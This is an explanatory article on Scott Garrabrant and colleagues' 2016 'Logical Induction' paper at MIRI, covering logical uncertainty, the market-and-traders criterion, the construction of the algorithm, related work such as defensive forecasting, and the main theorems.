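# Scott Garrabrant and the 2016 Logical Induction paper at MIRI

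## The authors at MIRI and the problem of logical uncertainty

Scott Garrabrant is a mathematician known chiefly for logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner with limited time to think should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it cannot yet prove or refute. He wrote *Logical Induction* (2016) with four colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor. The paper sets a standard for these probabilities and gives an algorithm that meets it, though the algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

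MIRI in 2016 was a small research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It worked on basic mathematical questions about AI systems smarter than people, and in a public question session that October MIRI (2016) explained that its researchers cared less about building practical systems than about what one could achieve in principle, even with unlimited computing power. Soares, then its head, had named five big open problems the year before:

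- reasoning well about logical facts that one has not worked out;
- finding the best available decision, given a model of the world and a set of goals;
- learning about an environment from inside it;
- working out what an agent's goals refer to in a realistic model of the world;
- reasoning about the behavior of smarter reasoners.

Soares had said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of the five problems within five years. Garrabrant's result came much sooner, and Soares counted it as progress on two of them, perhaps three. He also called it "only one step" and said it was not a tool for making actual AI systems safe.

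Garrabrant began thinking about probabilities for logical sentences in 2013, before he joined MIRI. He was then a doctoral student in mathematics at UCLA, applying theoretical computer science to enumerative combinatorics (the counting of finite structures). He met Abram Demski, one of the few other people working on the problem, at a local discussion group, and in 2014 the two started a study group on it in Los Angeles. Garrabrant attended MIRI's summer fellows program in 2015. MIRI's *Final fundraiser day announcing our new team* (2015) described him as one of the program's most impressive attendees, and that December MIRI (2015) reported that he had joined the research team full time.

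### Uncertainty that thinking could settle

In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) asked an audience of mathematicians what the 10^100th digit of π is, and guessed that most of them would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10. This answer seems sensible, even though the digit isn't random. The definition of π determines it, and it is unknown only because nobody has the computing power to find it.

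Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish it from the more familiar kind with the example of a computer whose program we know. We might be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss we did not see, which we can settle only by looking at the coin. Or we might know the input but be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, and we have not done the calculation. In that case, thinking alone can and should change our minds. Most practical uncertainty mixes the two.

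Mathematicians often face logical uncertainty. "Logical Induction" opens with the examples of the Riemann hypothesis and the twin prime conjecture, which both had a good deal of evidence but no proof in 2016. (A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November 2026.) When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, the authors were tempted to believe more strongly in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, but they knew of no principled way to decide how much more strongly.

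Bayes' theorem cannot handle this kind of uncertainty, because the laws of probability require certainty about arithmetic. If A implies B, then "A and not B" is a contradiction and has probability 0, so all of A's probability lies within B's, and P(A) ≤ P(B). Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it is a theorem of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. Then P(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ P(φ), so a reasoner who obeys the laws of probability must be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same argument applied to its negation forces P(φ) to 0. Either way, the reasoner cannot assign φ a probability of 10%.

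This built-in assumption is called logical omniscience: a reasoner in standard probability theory knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. (A shorter version of the 2016 paper, by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), is titled *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*.) Logicians call an assignment of probabilities coherent if it gives probability 1 to every theorem and adds up correctly over mutually exclusive sentences. Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that a coherent assignment amounts to a weighted mixture of all the consistent ways to fill in what the axioms leave undecided. A coherent reasoner can therefore be uncertain about undecidable sentences but not about the digits of π. As Yuan points out, it can revise its beliefs on accepting a new axiom, but it can never change its mind just by thinking for longer, as people do.

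One obvious fix is to require P(A) ≤ P(B) only once someone has proved that A implies B. Ian Hacking proposed something like this in 1967, and Paul Christiano did so in 2014. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open the more interesting question of what the probabilities should be before the proof is found. There is often relevant evidence by then. For example, someone choosing between two sorting programs, quicksort and mergesort, may know that quicksort is usually faster. That knowledge bears on which will be faster on today's data, and running both to find out would defeat the purpose of choosing.

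### Dutch books

The classic defense of the laws of probability is an argument about betting that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed around the 1930s. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to a reasoner, that together guarantee the reasoner a loss. Suppose a reasoner gives both φ and "not φ" a probability of 40% and will trade at those prices. A bookie buys two tickets from the reasoner for 40 cents each, one that pays $1 if φ is true and one that pays $1 if φ is false. Exactly one ticket wins, so the bookie collects $1 on tickets that cost 80 cents, and the reasoner loses 20 cents whether or not φ is true. The bookie can do this without any opinion about φ, because the two prices add up to less than $1.

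The reasoner can protect itself against this trick by raising both prices to 50 cents. But suppose φ is the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is even. A bookie who has computed the digit buys the winning ticket for 50 cents and collects $1. This loss is as certain as the other one, because the digit could not have been different. The philosopher Ellery Eells concluded in 1990 that to run a Dutch book in de Finetti's sense, a bookie only has to know one logical fact that the reasoner does not. Avoiding every Dutch book therefore requires logical omniscience, so every finite reasoner fails the argument's test, however careful it is.

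Hacking and Eells both wanted a weaker test that a limited reasoner could pass. Logical induction is such a test. Roughly, it requires only that no bookie with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited gains at limited risk.

### Two half-solutions

When MIRI set out its research agenda in early 2015, Soares and his colleague Benya Fallenstein wrote that "no satisfactory theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty yet exists", in a report that MIRI introduced in *New report* (2015). Part of the problem was that nobody knew what would count as satisfactory. Researchers listed what a good reasoner ought to do and tried to find out which of those things were possible together.

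By the spring of 2016, MIRI had narrowed its list to two abilities, which MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) describes. First, a good reasoner should notice provable relations between claims before it can settle the claims themselves. If one claim is that a program outputs an odd number and another is that it outputs an even number, their probabilities should sum to at most 1 well before anyone runs the program. Second, it should pick up statistical patterns. After seeing that the digits of π tend to be evenly spread, it should give a probability of about 10% to "the 10^100th digit of π is a 7". Garrabrant led the work on both abilities, and three papers record it.

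The oldest concerns statistical patterns. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015, published in conference proceedings in 2016), Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues built a test around a sequence of powers of 3, written 3↑ⁿ3. The first term is 27, the second is 3²⁷ (about 7.6 trillion), and the third is a tower of 3s about 7.6 trillion levels high, whose first digit probably nobody will ever know. Benford's law holds that in many naturally occurring collections of numbers, the first digit is 1 about 30.1% of the time (log₁₀ 2). A method passes the Benford test if the probability it assigns to "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1" approaches log₁₀ 2 as n grows.

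Anyone can pass by writing the number into the program, so the authors generalized the test to every sequence of sentences whose truth values look like tosses of a biased coin. Their definition of "look like" is exact. Let a program W, written in k bits and running within a set time limit, pick out sentences from the sequence, and let r be the share of true ones among the first m that it picks. The sequence counts as patternless with probability p if, for some constant c and for every W and every m from 3 up,

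|r − p| < c · k · √(log log m) / √m.

Independent coin tosses would almost surely stay within this bound. To assign a probability to a sentence, the algorithm tests candidate values against short programs. A challenger program looks for a group of sentences that are true more or less often than the candidate value predicts. A defender program then narrows the group to a class of similar sentences for which the value is accurate. The algorithm outputs the value that does best against its strongest challenger. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that this algorithm passes the generalized test. However, they could not tell whether its probabilities would converge for a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute, and they ended by asking whether one machine could pass the test and also converge to coherent beliefs.

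*Inductive Coherence*, by Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), deals with provable relations between sentences. Earlier work by Demski had produced probabilities that become coherent in the limit of unlimited computing time, but this guarantee is weak because a method can give a theorem any probability until it finds the proof. Inductive coherence is a stronger condition. If a program quickly lists triples of sentences, and exactly one sentence in each triple is provably true, then the probabilities that the method gives to the nth triple at step n must have a sum that approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proofs are far too long for the method to have found by then. The probability of a contradiction must also go to 0, and probabilities must converge along any quickly listed sequence in which each sentence provably implies the next.

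These conditions force the probability of any theorem toward 1. In a triple made up of a theorem and two contradictions, the three probabilities approach a sum of 1 and those of the contradictions approach 0, so the theorem's must approach 1. A method that meets the conditions will therefore assign high probability to the theorems in any quickly generated stream about as fast as they appear. A modified version of Demski's method meets the conditions. It runs randomly chosen programs, favoring short ones, treats their output as claims, and accepts whatever it cannot yet show to be inconsistent with the claims accepted so far. There was no reason to expect that it would assign a probability of 10% to a distant digit of π having a particular value.

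In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) returned to statistical patterns, this time using machine learning. Their learner sees the results of small computations and must predict those of large ones, so it waits longer and longer to find out whether it was right. With such delays, ranking forecasters by their total error, as is usual, can favor the wrong one. Suppose the learner must predict a series of fair coins, the first coin once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times, and so on, always before seeing how that coin landed. The right forecast is 50% every time. But whenever the latest coin lands heads, a forecaster who always predicts heads moves far ahead, because that coin accounts for about nine tenths of all the predictions so far. At that point this forecaster has at most about a tenth of the greatest possible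 error, while one who always predicts 50% has a quarter. The paper's algorithm, EvOp, avoids this problem by comparing forecasters only on predictions spaced far enough apart that each is made after the result of the previous one is known. It converges to the best possible forecasts on any subsequence where one of the forecasters it consults already makes them. That is a demanding condition, and Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor described their bounds on the speed of convergence as very weak.

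Each ability could therefore be achieved separately, but the methods had little in common. One came from logic and the other from machine learning, and neither helped with the other's problem. MIRI ended its April 2016 post by asking whether a single algorithm could have both abilities.

### Who did what

Garrabrant already had an outline of the answer by then. It had come to him in February, on his walk to work. He saw that both abilities follow from one condition on a reasoner's probabilities: no gambler who starts with finite wealth, sees the probabilities each day and can choose when to bet should be able to win without limit. One sort of gambler can profit from a reasoner that misjudges the frequency of 7s in π, and another from a reasoner whose beliefs stay incoherent in the limit. Taylor pointed out that it would help to consider only gamblers whose bets vary continuously with the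 probabilities. The same day, she and Garrabrant showed that some set of probabilities is safe from all such gamblers.

The group spent most of the next six months cleaning up the theory, and for much of that time they were unsure whether to make it public. In the question session, Benson-Tilsen recalled that they repeatedly rewrote the notation, proof techniques and theorem statements, and that outside readers commented on drafts. Soares thought in retrospect that they could have written less, and faster.

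In *New paper*, MIRI's announcement, Soares wrote that Garrabrant developed logical induction while trying to solve the open problem of that spring. Critch did much to present the work. In his slides of 6 August 2016, also titled *Logical Induction* and made before the paper's release, he called its central condition the "Garrabrant induction criterion", a name that the published version dropped. He also spoke on the subject that year at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, in San Francisco.

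Critch joined MIRI as a research fellow in September 2015. He held a doctorate in mathematics from Berkeley, where he had applied algebraic geometry to machine learning models. He had also cofounded the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on decision-making, and then worked as an algorithmic stock trader at Jane Street Capital. He left MIRI in 2017 for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where he worked full time until 2021. He also founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that helps research groups with their operations. By the spring of 2022 his main job was running Encultured AI, a company he cofounded, and he spent about a day a week on research at Berkeley. The company now does business as HealthcareAgents, according to MATS's biography *Andrew Critch*.

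Taylor joined MIRI in August 2015 with a master's degree in computer science from Stanford, and by October 2016 was leading a new research program there on the safety of machine learning systems. Garrabrant later developed two more mathematical frameworks, Cartesian frames and finite factored sets.

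## How the logical induction criterion and algorithm work

In Garrabrant's condition, a gambler bets against a reasoner's probabilities. To make this precise, Garrabrant and colleagues describe the reasoner as a market for shares in mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. Every day the reasoner posts a price for each sentence and must buy or sell as many shares as a trader wants at that price.

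### Proofs, prices and traders

Proofs come from a deductive process, a computable procedure that adds to a list of proved sentences day by day. The paper's standard example uses Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. On day n, the list Dₙ contains every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. One can also picture mathematicians submitting machine-checked proofs to a database. Either way, the process is slow, and the reasoner should assign sensible probabilities to sentences well before their proofs arrive.

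A market is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃, …, one for each day, in which every price is a rational number from 0 to 1. These are the only requirements, so a sequence that prices every sentence at 1/2 every day counts as a market.

Valuing a share in an unsettled sentence requires a definition of which outcomes are still possible. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is propositionally consistent if it follows the rules for words such as "and", "or" and "not". For example, it must make "φ and ψ" true exactly when it makes both φ and ψ true. It need not follow the rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" may be false in it. A world is plausible on day n if it is propositionally consistent and makes every sentence in Dₙ true. This test is weak so that a limited reasoner can apply it. A truth table is enough for finitely many sentences, whereas checking a world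 against everything that follows from the axioms would require logical omniscience.

A trader is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day n consists of some sentences and, for each, a formula for the number of shares to buy, with negative numbers for sales. The formula can use any prices up to and including that day's, and can combine them by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two numbers, and division in which the divisor is never less than 1. For instance, a strategy might buy max(0, a − b) shares, where a is the price of φ on day 6 and b is the price of ψ on day 7. If those prices are 50 and 20 cents, it buys 0.3 of a share.

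Each strategy also includes a cash term. Buying three shares of φ at 40 cents and selling two of ψ at 30 cents costs a net 60 cents, so the trader's holdings are −0.6 + 3φ − 2ψ. Every trade is worth zero at that day's prices. A trader gains only if the shares later turn out to be worth more than it paid, or if the prices are inconsistent with each other.

A trader needs very little knowledge to exploit a contradiction. One strategy in the paper compares the prices of φ and "not not φ", then buys the cheaper one and sells the same amount of the more expensive one. The number of shares equals the price difference in dollars. If φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 60, the strategy buys 0.2 of a share of φ for 8 cents and sells 0.2 of a share of "not not φ" for 12. The two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so the trader keeps 4 cents whatever φ means.

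A trader is efficiently computable if some program can write out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The program can take longer on later days, but its running time cannot grow exponentially.

### Exploitation and the criterion

A trader's holdings on day n are all the cash and shares it has acquired by then. Their value in a world W is W(T₁ + … + Tₙ), where Tᵢ is the trade made on day i. The trader exploits the market if the set of these values, taken over every day n and every world plausible on day n, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

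Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 10. Until then, the sentence is false and the shares are worthless in some plausible worlds. From day 10 on, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world.

| Day | Spent so far | Worst plausible net worth | Best plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
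| 9 | $4.50 | −$4.50 | +$4.50 |
| 10 | $5.00 | +$5.00 | +$5.00 |
| 110 | $55.00 | +$55.00 | +$55.00 |

The trader's net worth never falls below −$4.50 in any plausible world and grows by 50 cents a day without limit, so the trader exploits the market.

The lower bound rules out strategies with unbounded risk. Suppose a trader buys 10 shares of a sentence at a low price and sells them at a high one, then does the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000, and so on. The trader profits each round, but its worst plausible net worth between buying and selling falls further each time, without limit, so this is not exploitation.

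A market satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a given deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to that process. Such a market is a logical inductor over the process. In slides prepared for Garrabrant and colleagues, Critch states the same condition as an implication: for every polynomial-time trader, if its worst plausible worth is bounded below, then its best plausible worth is bounded above.

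The criterion also constrains the prices of undecidable sentences, even though shares in them never pay out. In another example from the paper, the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither prove nor refute φ or ψ individually. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in all. Once "φ or ψ" appears on the list of theorems, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 together and the trader is at least $5 ahead. If the market keeps offering these prices, the trader can exploit it by repeating the purchase.

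### Why trades must be continuous

To resist exploitation by traders, a market has to set its prices based on the trades they are about to make, but those trades depend on the prices. This circularity can leave the market with no good price. Let χ be a sentence that amounts to "I am true if and only if my price today is below 50 cents". Arithmetic can express such sentences through the technique Gödel used to construct a sentence about its own provability.

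Suppose a trader buys one share of χ whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise. If the price is 40 cents, χ is true and the trader gains 60 cents. If the price is 50 cents, χ is false and the trader has sold a worthless share for 50 cents. The trader makes a profit of at least 50 cents at every possible price.

The definition of a trader excludes this strategy because a trader's formula may use only continuous operations, so a small enough change in the prices changes the order only slightly. A permitted trader must shift gradually from buying to selling. It might buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and change its order steadily in between. At 50 cents it does nothing, so the market can post that price and lose nothing to it. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on how precisely a trader can read the prices.

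"Logical Induction" also proves a result about a long series of such sentences, in which the nth sentence is true if and only if its own price on day n is below a threshold, say 80 cents. A logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows. The price gets so close to the threshold that efficient traders cannot tell which side it will fall on, and to them the sentence looks about 80% likely to be true. The paper compares this to a friend with a very precise brain scanner who asks how likely you think the claim "At ten tomorrow morning, you will give this claim a probability below 80%" is to be true. Growing confidence in the claim makes it false and growing doubt makes it true, so your probability hovers around 80%.

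### Building a logical inductor

The main theorem of the paper is that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor. The proof constructs one.

The algorithm begins with a list of all efficiently computable traders. No algorithm can determine in general whether a program runs in polynomial time, so the construction pairs every program with every polynomial and uses the polynomial as a time limit. If the program produces a valid strategy for day n within the limit, the trader uses it, and otherwise the trader does nothing that day. The resulting list contains every efficiently computable trader and no others.

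The algorithm then caps each trader's losses. Given a budget of b dollars, it scales down each day's trade just enough to keep the trader's net worth from falling below −b in any plausible world. A trader whose net worth has reached −b in some plausible world can never trade again. With a budget of $2, the trader that buys "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents would buy four shares and then have to stop, six days before the proof. With a budget of $5, it would trade exactly as before, since its worst position is −$4.50. Nobody knows in advance what budget a trader will need, so the algorithm runs a copy of every trader with every whole-dollar budget. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so a copy with a large enough budget exploits the market too.

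Next, the algorithm merges all these copies into one trader, which the paper calls a trading firm. Oscar Cunningham, explaining the method in a comment on the post by Yuan, called it a "super-bookie". The firm adds up the copies' orders, giving weight 2^(−k−b) to the copy of the kth trader with budget b, and it brings in the kth trader on day k. Two facts follow from these weights:

- The firm's net worth never falls below −$2 in a plausible world. Each copy can lose at most b dollars, and the sum of b · 2^(−k−b) over all k and b is 2.
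- The firm receives a fixed fraction of each copy's winnings. If the third trader on the list exploits the market with a budget of $5, the firm gets 1/256 of its winnings, less at most $2 for the losses of all the other copies. If the winnings have no limit, neither does 1/256 of them.

If any efficiently computable trader exploits a market, the firm exploits it too. The firm is too slow to be efficiently computable, but it is computable, even though its orders are an infinite sum. Only the first n traders are active on day n, and a budget has no effect if it is larger than the most any of them could have lost so far, so a finite expression can replace the infinitely many terms for such budgets.

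The algorithm must still find prices at which the firm gains almost nothing. The firm's strategy for day n is a formula that gives its orders at any possible prices, and the algorithm has this formula before it sets prices. A list of prices for the sentences the firm might trade can be adjusted as follows: each price rises by the number of shares the firm would buy at the listed prices, or falls by the number it would sell, but stops at $0 or $1. This adjustment is continuous because the firm's strategy is continuous, and it always produces a list of prices between $0 and $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that any such adjustment leaves at least one list unchanged.

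If the adjustment leaves the price list unchanged, the firm can only be buying shares that already cost $1 or selling shares that already cost $0, because any other trade would have moved a price. A share is never worth more than $1 or less than $0, so these trades can't make a profit in any world.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the list exists but gives no way to find it, and the prices in the list might be irrational. The algorithm therefore tries lists of rational prices one by one until it finds one at which the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in every world. By continuity, such a list exists close to the exact solution. Each check is finite because the firm trades only finitely many sentences on a given day. The algorithm prices all other sentences at 0.

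Over all days, the firm gains less than ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = $1 in total. So the firm does not exploit the market, and therefore no efficiently computable trader does.

Individual traders can still make money. In the example of the third trader with a budget of $5, the firm gains less than $1 and the other copies lose at most $2, so this copy's winnings must stay below 256 × $3 = $768. For the hundredth trader with the same budget, the limit is about 10³² dollars. The market may therefore take a very long time to stop making mistakes that a trader far down the list could correct.

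### Running time and convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues give no running time for the algorithm. They call the running time "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and searches the rational prices. They chose their definitions for clarity rather than speed, and elsewhere they describe the running time as "abysmal".

A logical inductor's prices must be too hard for its traders to compute, so some slowness is unavoidable. If a program could compute a market's prices in polynomial time, an efficiently computable trader could run it, find today's exact price for the sentence χ, and place a fixed order to buy or sell one share accordingly. A fixed order is continuous, so the rule that blocked the abrupt trader would allow it. By waiting for each bet to settle before placing the next, the trader would make at least 50 cents per bet at limited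 risk, which the logical induction criterion rules out.

One could make the method faster by admitting fewer traders, for example only those that run in time proportional to n or n². The construction works in the same way, but the resulting market learns fewer patterns. Garrabrant and his coauthors expected a tradeoff between running time and how quickly prices settle, and left it to others to quantify.

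In every implementation, the price of each provable sentence approaches $1, but no computable function gives, for every provable sentence, a day after which its price stays within a given distance of $1. An algorithm could use such a function to decide whether any sentence φ is provable. It would search for a proof while checking, for smaller and smaller distances, whether φ's price stays within that distance of $1 after the day the function gives. If φ is provable, the search finds a proof. If it is not, its price settles below $1 and eventually fails a check. No algorithm can decide provability in a theory strong enough to describe computations, so no such function exists.

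### Solomonoff induction and defensive forecasting

"Logical Induction" compares its algorithm with Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The method predicts a sequence of bits by a weighted vote among all the programs that could be producing it. It gives simpler programs more weight and drops those that conflict with the bits observed so far. No computer can run it in full, but combining many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones is common in machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that logical induction would likewise lead to usable methods.

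Solomonoff induction gives less weight to more complex programs, and logical induction's trading firm similarly gives less weight to traders further down its list. Both methods also start with very little information. The pricing algorithm treats basic arithmetical sentences as just numbered items, and the deductive process supplies only facts such as "#92305 or #19666 is true".

Each of Solomonoff's programs has to predict the entire sequence, whereas a trader can specialize in one kind of mistake, such as different prices for φ and "not not φ". The combined prices can then reflect many patterns even though each trader tracks only one. With unlimited time, logical inductors also match Solomonoff's method at predicting sequences of bits. Garrabrant and colleagues state in the 2017 version that the limiting prices give every finite string of bits at least a fixed fraction of the probability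 that Solomonoff's method gives it.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, objected that it is misleading to sum up the contrast by calling Solomonoff's method uncomputable and Garrabrant's computable. Solomonoff induction becomes computable if one limits the complexity of the programs it considers, and logical induction becomes uncomputable if one lifts the limit on the traders. The sentence χ shows why the second claim is right. Without a time limit, a trader could compute the prices of any computable market in advance and bet on χ accordingly, so no computable market would be safe from all computable traders. The more important difference is that Solomonoff induction uses programs that predict everything, while logical induction uses traders that correct particular errors.

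Kosoy also thought that accounts of logical induction should mention defensive forecasting as a precursor. In this approach, a forecaster chooses probabilities to defeat a known betting strategy. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) describes it as a game played in rounds. In each round, a player called Skeptic announces a continuous function S, where S(p) is the number of tickets it will buy if the forecast is p. Forecaster then announces p, and the outcome y turns out to be 0 or 1. Skeptic's capital changes by S(p) · (y − p).

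Forecaster can always prevent this capital from growing. If S(p) = 0 for some p, Forecaster announces that p. Otherwise, Forecaster announces 1 if S is positive everywhere and 0 if S is negative everywhere. This is the argument used to set prices in logical induction, applied to a single sentence. The resemblance extends to self-reference. The statistician Philip Dawid constructed a sequence in which the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, which makes every forecaster look badly calibrated. Vovk and colleagues observed that defensive forecasts on this sequence approach 0.5, and that nobody who reads the forecasts with only finite precision can detect the fault. A logical inductor's prices for sentences like χ behave the same way.

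The idea is older still. *Predictions as statements and decisions* (Vovk, 2006) credited Takemura with a first version of the result in 2004 and related it to a lemma by Levin about tests of randomness. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* (2005) extends the theorem to forecasts with many components, which is closer to pricing many sentences at once. The method is also practical when there is only one number to forecast. Vovk and colleagues ran a version on a random sequence of 1,000 bits and found each forecast by halving an interval ten times. Researchers still work on the method, and *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) surveys its algorithms.

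In their review of earlier work, Garrabrant and colleagues cite Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock's 2012 learning algorithm based on prediction markets as closely related, but they do not mention defensive forecasting. Kosoy's point is fair for the price-setting step, but the rest of the construction deals with a problem that the forecasting game does not have. Forecaster learns the outcome at the end of every round, while in a market in mathematical sentences, a proof may take indefinitely long or never come. Logical induction therefore has to value shares across all plausible worlds and cap each trader's losses in every one of them.

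## What was proved, what was not, and how the paper was received

Garrabrant and colleagues derive dozens of theorems from the single condition that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. To prove that the prices have some good property, they usually suppose that the prices lack it and describe a trader that would then make unlimited money at limited risk. The trader only has to exist, so its program can contain facts that nobody would know how to find, such as the day a price settles down.

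### Prices in the long run

The first theorem is that the price of every sentence converges. Suppose instead that the price of some sentence keeps falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever. A trader can start buying at 45 cents, own one share by the time the price reaches 40, start selling at 55 and finish selling by 60. It makes at least 10 cents on each swing and never owns more than one share, so its risk stays small while its profits grow without limit. Trading gradually satisfies the rule that trades must vary continuously with prices.

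The limiting prices are also coherent, and a different trader enforces each part of coherence. One of them makes probabilities add up over mutually exclusive sentences. Suppose the axioms prove that φ and ψ are not both true, but the prices settle at 30 cents for φ, 40 cents for ψ and 60 cents for "φ or ψ". Once that proof is on the list, the trader can sell one share each of φ and ψ every day for a total of 70 cents and buy one share of "φ or ψ" for 60. The payouts on these shares cancel out in every plausible world, so the trader keeps 10 cents a day.

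A third result is that the price of a sentence the axioms neither prove nor refute can't approach 0 or 1. A trader could buy one share of such a sentence when the price drops below 50 cents, another when it drops below 25, another below 12.5, and so on, never spending more than $1 in all. If the price went to 0, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares, and since the axioms never refute the sentence, there would always be a plausible world in which every share was worth $1. A similar trader that sells shares keeps the price away from 1.

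Demski's earlier method already gave coherent probabilities in the limit, so these results were not the paper's main contribution. The harder task is to assign good probabilities to sentences before anyone can prove them.

### Getting ahead of the proofs

A very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2 even though the axioms cannot prove this as a general rule. They can still prove each single case, such as "on input 50, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2", because a record of the program's run on that input is a proof. The runs get longer, so the proof for input n may arrive long after day n. But the sentences are easy to write down, so the theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call provability induction applies. Under this theorem, if an efficient program can list a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however long the proofs take.

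The trader behind this result waits for a day n on which the nth sentence costs less than, say, 95 cents. It buys one share, holds it until the proof arrives, and then repeats this with the next underpriced sentence. It never risks more than $1 and earns at least 5 cents each time, so the market cannot underprice the sentences forever. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received a stream of unproved formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before he had a proof.

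The choice of one sentence per day makes little difference. The even-numbered and odd-numbered sentences each form an efficiently computable sequence, so the market also learns to price two new sentences correctly per day, and by similar arguments n² sentences by day n. Learning may still be slow, because the trader makes one bet per proof and profits slowly if the proofs take a long time. Better traders could profit sooner, but the theorem gives no date by which the market must be pricing the sentences correctly.

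If we know only that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2, the market's prices for "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" must add up to about $1 by day n, since otherwise a trader could profit by buying or selling all three together. The same holds for more complicated relationships. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven prices will eventually add up to about $3, even while it remains hard to tell which three are true. This covers the first of the two abilities MIRI was looking for in the spring of 2016.

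### Patterns that look random

The second ability was to give a probability of about 10% to a claim such as "this distant digit of π is a 7". In the paper, the nth claim is that digit number Ack(n, n) of π is a 7. The paper uses the Ackermann function, Ack, because it grows so fast that no computer could reach more than the first few of these digits.

Such a sequence counts as pseudorandom with frequency p if a fraction p of its sentences is true, and the same holds for any infinite selection from it that an efficient rule can make, including rules that use the market's prices. The theorem is that the price of the nth sentence on day n then approaches p. Suppose p is 10% but the price keeps dropping below 8 cents. A trader buys a share whenever this happens, with at most one unsettled share at a time. An efficient rule selects these purchases, so one in ten pays $1 in the long run. The trader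 pays at most 8 cents for shares that bring in 10 cents on average. Provability induction is the special case in which p is 100%.

The result for π assumes that its digits are evenly spread and that no efficient rule can pick out the 7s. Yuan points out that nobody has proved even the first of these. If there were such a rule, the prices would have to reflect it.

A harder case corresponds to the repeated coin forecasts in the group's earlier work on delayed feedback. One sentence depends on whether a certain distant digit is even, the next ten all depend on a second digit, the next hundred on a third, and so on, so the overall share of true sentences never converges. A stronger version of the theorem handles this much as the earlier work did, by considering only selections of sentences spaced so that each is settled before the next comes up. Judged this way, the sentences look like fair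 coin flips, and their prices approach 50 cents.

### Beliefs about its own beliefs

Arithmetic can describe computations, and a logical inductor is a computation, so some of the sentences it prices are about its own prices. One theorem, called introspection, concerns statements such as "today's price of φ is between 60 and 70 cents". If φ's price is clearly inside that range, the statement's own price will be close to $1, and if φ's price is clearly outside, it will be close to $0. The theorem needs this margin because of the self-referential sentences discussed above, whose prices stay very near a threshold. The margin shrinks to zero over time. Like provability induction, the theorem applies to sequences of such statements and guarantees nothing about any single one.

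Self-trust relates a logical inductor's current prices to its future ones. In the long run, its price for a sentence today is approximately its expected value for the price on a later day, so it will not price a sentence at 60 cents when its expected price for next week is 80. The probability it assigns to a sentence φ, given that φ's price will later exceed 95 cents, is at least about 95%, even if today's price is low.

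A sensible reasoner should not always defer to its future self. Let φ be the sentence "the price of φ next week will be below 50 cents". Given that next week's price is 50 cents or more, φ is certainly false, so the reasoner should not defer in this case. Garrabrant and his colleagues therefore state the theorem with a blurred threshold instead of a sharp one, to allow for this exception. Gödel's results rule out strong forms of self-trust for systems that only prove theorems, and Garrabrant and his colleagues thought the form they had found was subtle enough to deserve its own paper.

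### Which goals it meets

"Logical Induction" lists 17 properties that philosophers and mathematicians have wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. Logical inductors have the first twelve, which include good calibration and a workable notion of conditional probability as well as the properties described so far. Garrabrant and his colleagues designed the algorithm to meet only two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the other ten followed. They take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning is, much as the Dutch book argument supports the laws of probability. That seems fair, though they acknowledge that some of the twelve hold only in the limit or with errors that shrink very slowly.

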